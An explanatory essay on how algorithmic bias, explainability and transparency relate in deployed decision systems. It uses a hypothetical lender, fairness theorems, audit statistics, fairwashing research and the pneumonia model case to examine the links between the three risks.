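# Algorithmic bias, explainability and transparency: how the three risks are connected in deployed AI systems

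## What the three risks are and how they are said to be connected

AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or medical treatment. Three risks come up in almost every discussion of these systems. Algorithmic bias is the risk that a system's results are systematically worse for one group of people without good reason. Lack of explainability is the risk that nobody can give understandable reasons for an output, even an accurate one. Lack of transparency is the risk that outsiders cannot get usable information about the system, its data, its use or its results.

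Statements of AI ethics tend to list these risks together. Of 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability, 26 also deal with fairness, according to *Beyond XAI* (2023). An earlier review, cited in *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024), found that transparency was the most common principle in ethical frameworks. Whether progress on one risk brings progress on the others needs checking, as a worked example shows, but listing them together makes it easy to assume that it does.

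### A lender and its model

An imaginary lender uses a model to screen loan applications. The model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B. The groups differ in ethnic origin, which is a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination). The model's inputs include postcode but not group membership.

The model predicts repayment equally well in both groups. In each group, about nine in ten applicants given a 90% chance of repaying do repay.

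A model with no information about groups can produce such a gap from postcode alone. Suppose the town has two postcodes, North and South, and the model approves 66% of applicants from North and 36% from South, with no difference between groups inside either postcode. If 80% of group A's applicants live in North, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 36% = 60%. If 20% of group B's applicants live in North, group B's rate is 0.2 × 66% + 0.8 × 36% = 42%. Postcode is acting as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. If people in North do repay more often than people in South, regardless of group, the predictions are right for everyone and the gap is still there. The model would meet some measures of fairness and fail others, and this conflict has a mathematical basis.

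Lawyers distinguish two ways in which the lender might be discriminating. Disparate treatment (in Europe, direct discrimination) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact (in Europe, indirect discrimination) means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. In US employment law, according to an article in the National Law Review, disparate treatment is intentional, whereas disparate impact can be unlawful without proof of intent. Marking applicants down for belonging to group B would be disparate treatment, and so would choosing postcode in order to keep group B out. Nothing in the example suggests that the lender did either. Its rule is neutral but there is a gap between the groups, so whether this is disparate impact depends on whether the lender can justify using postcode.

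Group B's approval rate is 0.70 of group A's (42% divided by 60%). A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and the lender would have to approve 48% of group B to reach it. The rule comes from hiring guidelines, so for a lender it is just a familiar benchmark. It also measures only a difference in outcomes. The National Law Review article describes this sort of analysis as a statistical method, not a third theory of discrimination alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact.

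In the United States, such a number is losing legal weight. The Justice Department has concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, are unconstitutional, and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In credit, under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule effective July 21, 2026, the federal law against lending discrimination no longer covers disparate impact, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

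The number also doesn't show what caused the gap. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk-management framework that the US standards institute is now revising, sorts AI bias into three categories and notes that each can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. Systemic bias comes from institutions and the wider society. In the lender's town, decades of unequal access to housing and credit may have concentrated group B in South and left people there with less savings. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, for instance if the lender's training data included few borrowers from group B. The model predicts equally well for both groups, which makes this less likely here but doesn't rule it out. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret the output, as when a loan officer sees a low score and stops reading the application.

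### How the risks come apart

Now suppose the lender's model is a short, published scorecard that gives points for income, savings and postcode. Anyone can work out a score by hand. The approval rate for group B is still 42%, and if the lender has no good justification for using postcode, the system is biased even though it is transparent. NIST likewise notes that a transparent system is not necessarily a fair one. Disclosure may not be enough, according to Aula and Erkkilä, because harm can come from the way a fully transparent algorithm interacts with particular data in a particular setting. In this example, the scorecard looks harmless but causes harm because the lender uses it in a segregated town.

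If the lender keeps the same scorecard confidential, the system is explainable but secret. A scorecard is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. Staff could explain any refusal in a sentence, but the applicant gets a form letter because the lender has chosen not to disclose the reasons.

The lender might instead replace the scorecard with a model that combines thousands of small decision trees. Its predictions may be excellent, but nobody, including the lender's own analysts, can explain how it reached a particular refusal. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a 2024 discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, Chen compares this with aspirin, which doctors prescribed correctly long before anyone fully understood how it works. Patients needed to know the dosage and the precautions. The comparison is limited because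 a refused applicant may also want to know whether the lender treated someone else better, which is not a question patients ask about aspirin.

The lender can still offer a post-hoc explanation for a model of this kind, which a separate method produces after the model has run. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input, such as income or postcode, a share of the output. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as "with £3,000 more in savings, the loan would have been approved". An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, because the method that produces it is separate from the model.

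Opacity does not imply bias either. An investigator can calculate the lender's ratio of 0.70 from a list of decisions and each applicant's group, without inspecting the model. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) use this point to dispute the idea that a decision must be understandable before anyone can call it fair, because group outcome rates can show that a model meets a formal fairness criterion even when its decisions are unexplained.

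Official documents define these terms differently, which makes the distinctions harder to follow. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. Chen uses "explainability" for the why, and "transparency" for openness about the whole life of a system, from its data to its known limits. Chen also notes that the OECD's principles put transparency and explainability under one heading. Someone who demands "transparency" could therefore want a notice that a model is in use, the reasons for one refusal, or the code.

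### Sources of opacity, and who needs to know what

Opacity is the lack of usable information about a system. In the standard account, from 2016, the American sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity, which Aula and Erkkilä adopt for public policy. The simplest is secrecy, where an organisation withholds information, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read code or a statistical model even when they have access to it. The third is complexity, where a model's operations are so numerous and entangled that even experts with full access cannot follow them.

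The distinction matters because each source needs a different remedy. Publishing the model ends secrecy but doesn't help an applicant who can't read what the lender has published. The applicant can hire an expert to read it, but an expert can't follow thousands of interacting trees any better than anyone else. A simpler model removes the complexity, but the lender can still keep it secret.

Transparency also depends on who is asking. Chen lists what users, deployers and regulators each need. A deployer is whoever uses a system to make or support decisions about people, which here is the lender rather than the developer who built the system. The list needs two changes to fit the lender's case. It should separate the person affected by a decision from the person operating the system, since they are often different people. It should also include auditors, who conduct structured examinations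 of a system against a standard, here mostly one of fairness.

| Who | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why was the answer no, and what can be done about it? | Notice that a model played a part; the main reasons in plain language; a route to human review |
| Deployer | Does the model work on these applicants, and where does it fail? | Sources and handling of the data; details of the model; known risks and limits; results by group |
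| Auditor | Does the system meet the standard? | Decisions linked to group membership and repayment; a way to test the model with chosen inputs; for causes, the model and its training data |
| Regulator | Has the organisation obeyed the law? | Evidence on discrimination, accuracy and privacy; the justification for disputed inputs; who is responsible |

Refused applicants and auditors need mostly different information. An applicant has no use for training data, and an auditor learns almost nothing from a single refusal letter. Full disclosure of source code also serves applicants badly. Chen observes that trade secrets are an obstacle to it, and that most users are unwilling to sift through technical documents or unable to understand them. Aula and Erkkilä argue that many transparency measures lack a critical audience, meaning people with the knowledge and resources to scrutinise a decision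 and challenge it.

Information is also lost between organisations. If the lender bought its model from a developer, the developer may know nothing about North and South, and the lender may know little about the data behind the model. NTIA's *Information flow*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, warns that developers who don't know where a system will run may make inaccurate claims about it or fail to communicate its limits. In such a case, no one could explain the 0.70, even though nobody is hiding anything.

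### Five claimed connections

Much of the writing on how bias, explainability and transparency affect one another is imprecise. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 scientific articles that claim some benefit of explanation methods for fairness, and grouped the claims into seven types. One is very general (explanations help achieve fairness). Others are technical (explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it) or psychological (explanations help people judge fairness, make a system seem fairer, or let people build in their own idea of what is fair). The claims were highly optimistic, but often vague about the kind of fairness involved, who would benefit, and how.

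With secrecy and legal challenge added to the picture, the arguments come down to five claims:

1. Opacity hides discrimination.
2. Explanations expose discrimination.
3. Explanations can also mislead, or falsely reassure.
4. People who get no reasons cannot contest a decision or prove discrimination.
5. A remedy for one risk can worsen another.

Opacity is said to hide discrimination. NIST holds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is fair, and to keep determining it as the system changes. NTIA points out that people may not even know an AI system is being used. If the lender conceals its approval rates or its use of a model, the gap may never be discovered. If only the model's inner workings are obscure, an outsider can still find the gap from the results, as in the external audits that Aula and Erkkilä describe. The effect of opacity therefore depends on which of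 Burrell's sources is responsible. Secrecy about outcomes seems to be a much greater obstacle than complexity to finding out that a gap exists, while complexity matters more for finding out why.

The argument that explanations can expose bias starts with individual decisions. Chen imagines Alice, whose loan application is rejected by a bank's AI system without explanation. If biased training data caused the rejection, the bias may go uncorrected and harm other applicants, whereas a breakdown of the factors might reveal it. Researchers have tried to do this systematically by using feature attribution to check how much weight a model puts on a protected characteristic. In the lender's case, this check finds no bias because group membership is not an input and therefore gets zero weight. Postcode gets a large weight, but that looks suspicious only to someone who knows who lives where. Deck and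 colleagues say that, in general, low importance of a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi and Drobina, 2021) reviewed prominent explanation tools and found that many lack features that could be critical for detecting bias. It remains disputed whether better tools and better-informed readers would solve these problems.

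The clean result on group membership is accurate, but a regulator who took it as proof of fairness would be falsely reassured. More seriously, an organisation can use explanations to make a biased model look harmless. Critics call this fairwashing, and Deck and colleagues cite several demonstrations that it is technically possible. Explanations can also mislead unintentionally, when the method approximates the model badly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats explanations themselves as a possible source of unfairness. They might be less faithful for one group than for another, or their advice might be harder for one group to follow. For example, an applicant in South who learns that the loan would have been approved with a North address has received a true counterfactual explanation, but would have to move house to act on it.

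This is compatible with the claim that explanations expose discrimination, since each can hold for different methods, readers and producers of explanations. Who produces the explanation probably deserves more attention than it gets. The developer or lender usually chooses what to explain and how, and Deck and colleagues stress that people with less access and knowledge have to rely on that choice.

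The fourth claim, from NTIA, is that a lack of information may hinder people from asserting rights they already have. This claim conflates two tasks that require different evidence. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs the reasons for it, such as "your postcode counted against you", so that she can show that the lender had her income wrong or ask for a human review. To prove disparate impact, she needs the approval rates of both groups. Even a faithful explanation of her own case would not contain these, because the 0.70 figure is about thousands of other people. An applicant who has both kinds of evidence may still fail if the law gives her no claim, since Aula and Erkkilä note that knowledge of a harm is of little use when existing legal protections do not cover it. A current example is the US, where, according to Venable, the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision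 and enforcement even before its new rule took effect.

The last claim is that measures to reduce one risk can create or worsen other problems. A lender that destroys all records of group membership to avoid suspicion of using them can no longer calculate its own ratio. Removing group information from a model can make the model less fair. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests. Applicants with money can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, but a model without group information has to treat those scores as equivalent. Chen warns that disclosing too much detail may let attackers reconstruct the training data or the model itself. Chen also argues that a strict duty to explain could push high-stakes users towards simpler, less accurate models, though this assumes that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Protecting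 privacy can conflict with fairness too. NIST notes that privacy techniques can lower accuracy when data are sparse, as they would be for a small minority of the lender's applicants, and so affect decisions about fairness.

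## What mathematics shows about fairness, simplicity and inspection

The lender's model predicts repayment equally well in both groups but approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Seeing the code, the data and every past decision may not be enough to settle whether the model is biased, because common measures of fairness conflict, and even a completely open system can satisfy one measure and fail another.

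### Why measures of fairness conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out the conflict for tools that label criminal defendants high-risk or low-risk. The argument uses four numbers for each group:

- the base rate (p), the share of the group who go on to reoffend
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend
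- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label

One equation links them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

A tool with the same PPV and FNR for two groups can have different false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. For example, suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 for both groups. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, the tool catches 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 350 make up 60% of everyone labelled high-risk, so the tool also wrongly flags about 233 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 47%. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 30%, it catches 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or 20%.

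So a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group. A designer could lower that group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but its false negative rate would rise to 70%. In general, if base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless its high-risk labels are never wrong. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. This arithmetic is behind the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that had scored them.

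*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, which is closer to the lender's situation. The result concerns three conditions. The lender's model already satisfies the first, calibration within groups, meaning that in each group a score matches the share of people with that score who repay. The second, balance for the positive class, requires people who repay to have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who default. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates, and they can come close to holding together only if one of those two cases is close to true.

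Suppose that people who repay have the same average score, y, in two groups, and that people who default also have the same average score, x, in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share of its members who repay, so p·y + (1−p)·x = p, or x = (1−y) × p/(1−p). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the scores predict perfectly.

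A version of the lender's model that uses only postcode shows the conflict. Suppose 90% of applicants from North and 70% from South repay, regardless of group, and the model scores each applicant at the repayment rate for their postcode. These scores are calibrated in both groups. But among people who would repay, the average score is 87% in group A and 75% in group B, because a larger share of group B's good borrowers live in South. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of human loan officers would face the same choice.

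If the lender published everything, its critics could check all of these figures, and the two sides might agree on them and still disagree about bias. Disclosure would narrow the argument to which errors matter most, but neither disclosure nor the theorems can settle it. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the equation will still hold, but the base rates in it will be distorted.

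### What simplicity can cost

Another common proposal is to use simpler models, since a rule is easier to check if people can read it. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) accept that simple models may be easier to audit, but prove that, under a particular definition of simplicity, simplifying a model makes it less fair.

In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and admits some fraction of them. Each applicant has a set of features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the applicant's true merit from the features alone, so people with the same features have the same merit whatever their group. Group D is disadvantaged in that whenever features x imply more merit than features x′, the ratio of A-applicants to D-applicants is higher among people with x than among people with x′. A technical assumption rules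 out coincidental ties between averages.

The decision-maker sorts applicants into cells, scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average merit, and admits applicants from the highest-scoring cells first. A rule is simple if every cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open, and at least one cell mixes people of different merit. Dropping variables or using a short decision tree produces such a rule. Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

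The two theorems are as follows.

1. Every simple rule is strictly improvable. Some other rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and does better on both at some rate.
2. Take any rule that ignores group membership, never splits applicants with identical features, and has at least one cell that mixes people of different merit. Splitting its cells by group strictly improves efficiency and strictly worsens equity. (Here "strictly" means a change in that direction at some admission rate and no change the other way at any rate.)

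A numerical example illustrates the second theorem. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and one feature marks 60 of group A and 20 of group D as qualified. If the decision-maker can see that feature, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing. If the decision-maker drops it to keep the rule simple, all 200 applicants look alike, each with a 40% chance of being qualified. The group label then becomes informative, because the chance is 60% in group A and 20% in group D. A decision-maker with 100 places who ignores the label fills them at random and can expect to admit 40 qualified people, with half the places going to group D. A decision-maker who uses the label admits all of group A, including 60 qualified people, and nobody from group D.

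Something like this may have happened in US hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

In an extreme case, a group label can predict merit better than any single real qualification. In an example by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an applicant has merit if at least two of three features are present. Each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. If the decision-maker can look at only one variable to fill half the places, 97% of those chosen by group have merit, compared with 91% of those chosen by any one feature. Once all three features are known, merit does not depend on group.

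The same 200 applicants also illustrate the first theorem. The decision-maker could admit the 20 qualified members of group D first and fill the other 80 places at random from everyone else. That would admit about 47 qualified people and 56 members of group D, compared with 40 and 50 under the purely random draw.

Complex models are not necessarily fairer than simple ones. Ranking these applicants by the full feature would give the first 80 places to qualified people, but only a quarter of those places would go to group D, half the share that a random draw gives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example includes a similar case, where the perfectly accurate ranking admits a smaller share of group D than a one-variable rule does. The theorem establishes that a better rule exists, but a developer's more complex model may well not be that rule.

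The law may also bar the lender from using the better rule. In the example, that rule puts qualified members of group D ahead of equally qualified members of group A because of their group, which might be disparate treatment. Some simple rules can be improved only by treating applicants with identical features and the same group differently, for example by lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that in many settings decision-makers are allowed to consider the groups involved, such as people from disadvantaged areas, and that lawmakers should know the drawbacks of banning the use of group membership.

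Other limits seem at least as important. The definition of disadvantage requires more than a lower average in group D. In one counterexample, average merit is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D, but group D does better both among people who have the most important feature and among people who lack it (a case of Simpson's paradox). In that case, a simple rule can be impossible to improve, and adding the group label helps group D. The theorems also don't settle the question for linear models, such as the lender's published scorecard, which adds up points. The first theorem sets no minimum size for the improvement, so where an interpretable model matches a complex one in accuracy, the practical loss from simplicity might be tiny.

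### What a list of decisions can show

An auditor can find the lender's gap from a list of decisions and each applicant's group, and the list need not be long. For a random sample, the standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.60 − 0.42)² ≈ 117

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. About 117 decisions per group are therefore enough to detect a gap between 60% and 42%, whether the model is a scorecard or thousands of decision trees. Smaller gaps require many more decisions, about 1,530 per group for a gap between 60% and 55%.

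Outcome data can also reveal a gap that an explanation does not show. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. A feature attribution for the new model correctly gave sex no weight. Yet the two models agreed on more than 98% of test cases, and the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners shrank only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The new model had shifted weight to marital status and family relationship, which are proxies for sex.

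Begley and colleagues propose a better use of attribution, based on Shapley values. These values, from game theory, divide a total among contributors according to what each adds, on average, when it joins the others. The proposed method divides up the gap between groups, rather than a prediction or the model's accuracy as is usual. The shares must add up to the whole gap, so a developer can attribute less of it to one feature and more to another but can't make the total smaller without reducing the disparity itself. This protection comes from the outcome data, and the auditor has to know everyone's group to calculate the total.

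Outcome data cannot show what caused a gap or whether it is justified. In the lender's data, the 18-point gap disappears when the auditor compares applicants within the same postcode. Begley and colleagues use the term "resolving variables" for features on which it is not considered unfair to discriminate. Whether the auditor should count the gap as zero or 18 points depends on whether postcode is a resolving variable, and more data on decisions cannot settle that.

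Some fairness measures require data beyond the lender's decisions. To compare error rates, an auditor has to know which applicants would have repaid, and nobody can observe that for applicants the lender refused.

The data must also be genuine. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that, in a formal model of an audit, an auditor who relies on a single source cannot detect manipulation. A trusted second source makes detection possible, and how well it works depends on the quality of that source. An auditor might check the lender's records, which the lender could have altered, against letters that applicants received.

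### Whether explanations can certify fairness

A model can give people the same outcome while judging them differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard, gives the example of two applicants who differ only in their group and both get a loan. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Approval rates would not reveal this, and the survey proposes examining the explanations themselves for fairness.

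Popoola and Sheppard define explanations as fair if their distribution does not depend on group, given the relevant features:

P(explanation | relevant features, group A) = P(explanation | relevant features, group B)

The relevant features exclude the protected characteristic and its proxies. Among applicants with the same income and savings, the lender tells members of group B more often that their postcode counted against them. These explanations are unfair if postcode is a proxy, but fair if it is a relevant feature. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding which it is, and the outcome data could not settle that.

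It also doesn't require an explanation to be true or useful. A lender that sent every applicant the same vague letter would satisfy it perfectly. One of the five axioms that Popoola and Sheppard add can instead penalize faithful explanations, because it requires explanations to have a similar distribution in each group overall, without adjusting for relevant features. If members of group B have less in savings, a faithful method will mention savings to them more often and so do worse on this axiom.

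Their central claim is that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying this kind of fairness. It rests on a proposition about methods that can only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs. They argue that for any such method, there is a model with fair explanations and a model with unfair explanations for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations.

Read literally, the proposition is inconsistent. The definition of fairness is about the distribution of explanations, so if two models give the same people the same explanations, either both are fair or neither is. The proposition can hold if "the same distribution" refers to everyone's explanations pooled together. For example, there might be two groups of equal size with similar finances. One model gives income as the explanation to half of each group and savings to the other half, while another gives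 only income to group A and only savings to group B. The pooled explanations are identical, but an auditor who sorts them by group will see the difference.

The proof sketch points to a more serious possibility, in which the auditor's test inputs differ from real applications. The owner could then present a model that behaves well on the tests but treats real applicants unfairly, and the explanations would describe only the good behaviour. This is a real weakness of explanation-based audits, but it depends on the gap between test inputs and real cases. An auditor can narrow that gap by testing with real applications and comparing the answers with the decisions applicants actually received. Closing it entirely is hard because many explanation methods also feed in altered copies of each application, which may not look real. The proposition therefore supports a warning about what an auditor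 can conclude from explanations alone, but not a permanent limit on every post-hoc method regardless of what else the auditor knows.

Popoola and Sheppard's formula for the fairness of explanations compares existing members of group A with existing members of group B who share the same relevant features. With enough people in each group, an auditor can estimate both sides of that comparison from ordinary data. The paper is therefore mistaken in arguing that the fairness of explanations depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, which ordinary data cannot reveal without causal assumptions. Causal assumptions do matter in deciding which features are proxies. The survey also wrongly describes a passed audit as a "lower bound" on fairness. An audit that may miss some unfairness gives a lower bound on unfairness.

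Several of the survey's descriptions of earlier work don't match the papers. Its introduction credits *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) with proving that no post-hoc method of a certain general type can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. A later passage describes the paper much more accurately, as a set of specific attacks with no universal theorem. Anders and colleagues proved that two models can agree on all realistic data and still have very different explanations. Their proof covers methods based on how the output responds to small changes in the input, and it assumes that realistic data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. They then modified those methods and found the new versions considerably harder to manipulate, which suggests that the problem is not insoluble.

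In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector for manipulated explanations, although a table in the survey summarises the paper as "Detection impossibility". They also analysed why such explanations are difficult to avoid. The detector measures how closely a simple explanatory model matches the original in different subpopulations. The mismatch between subpopulations was significantly larger for deliberately deceptive explanations than for honest ones, and the detector still worked against an adversary who knew about it.

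The survey also cites Begley and colleagues as evidence from healthcare that minority patients receive less faithful explanations. Their experiments use data on incomes and reoffending, not patients, and test a way to divide a gap among features. The survey's claim has to rest instead on other studies that have measured differences in explanation quality between groups.

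## Whether accurate models have to be hard to explain

A lender needs a post-hoc explanation only if people can't read the model itself. It could switch to a model that people can follow instead of choosing among explanation methods. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of data.

### What a test score leaves out

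Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training. They score it by comparing its outputs with what happened, regardless of how the model produced them. A common measure for yes/no outcomes is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose that in the lender's test data everyone in South pays rent weekly and everyone in North pays monthly. A model that marks people down for living in South and one that marks them down for paying weekly will give identical outputs on that data and get the same accuracy score. The two models will give different outputs for the first applicant from South who pays monthly.

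### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, even though neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

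They did so because another system, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk was much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

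The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing from the same data. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not find out what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They fitted an additive model, which has this form:

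log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a graph of how one input, or a pair of inputs, raises or lowers the risk. The asthma rule appeared as one of these graphs, which an expert could delete or redraw. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. Caruana's team wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

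The additive models lost little or no accuracy on this task or on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
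| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The neural network isn't in this comparison, but on the same pneumonia data it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

A readable model helps only if the reader can recognise a bad rule. A doctor would question the asthma graph, but the same model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues could only speculate that retirement, changes in how doctors treat the very old, or chance might explain them, and they warn against reading the graphs as evidence of cause and effect. Size is also a problem. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and although someone can check the few that matter most for one patient, probably nobody will check them all.

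Fixing the asthma rule may also lower the test score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores higher on the test if it has learned the rule. He considers the model with the rule left in good enough for a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but not for treatment decisions.

### Rudin's argument against black boxes

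Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, credit or medical care rarely need a black box. By this she means a model that is either secret or too complicated to follow.

Her first premise is that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns, such as age, debts and prior arrests. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the contest data. In predicting rearrest, three short rules matched COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with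 two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. (The first rule openly uses sex, so a model can be perfectly readable and still raise a question of disparate treatment.)

Rudin adds that readability can improve accuracy. In her work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

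The second premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced the model exactly, it could replace the model. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust an explanation that disagrees with the model in, say, 10% of cases. This seems too strong, because a statement about one decision can be exactly true without reproducing the whole model. The lender can check "with £3,000 more in savings, the loan would have been approved" by running the model again. Rudin has a better, separate objection to counterfactual explanations, which is that the lender doesn't know which of several possible changes would be easiest for the applicant.

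Third, an explanation may be correct and still leave out too much. Heat maps showing which parts of an image a classifier used can be almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Her remaining premises are about how models are used. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the model lacks, and many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Long questionnaires also lead to more data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem, so this is an argument for models with fewer inputs.

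COMPAS is weak evidence about whether complexity makes models more accurate. By Rudin's own account, its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with the three rules therefore shows mainly that COMPAS's secrecy and length did not make it more accurate.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and hypothesizes that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Older evidence loosely supports this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remainder could matter a lot in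 a hospital.

The obvious objection comes from images and text, where deep learning is the "uncontested state-of-the-art", according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). Rudin accepts that images are harder, because nobody can write a short rule about pixels. Her answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and bases its prediction on those similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Still, it is less clear that people have a word for every useful pattern in an X-ray, as they do for a bird's throat.

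None of Rudin's three technical challenges concerns free text. An employer that screens CVs with a language model could switch to a scorecard only after someone had turned each CV into columns, such as years of experience. If a language model fills in those columns, the opacity moves to that earlier step.

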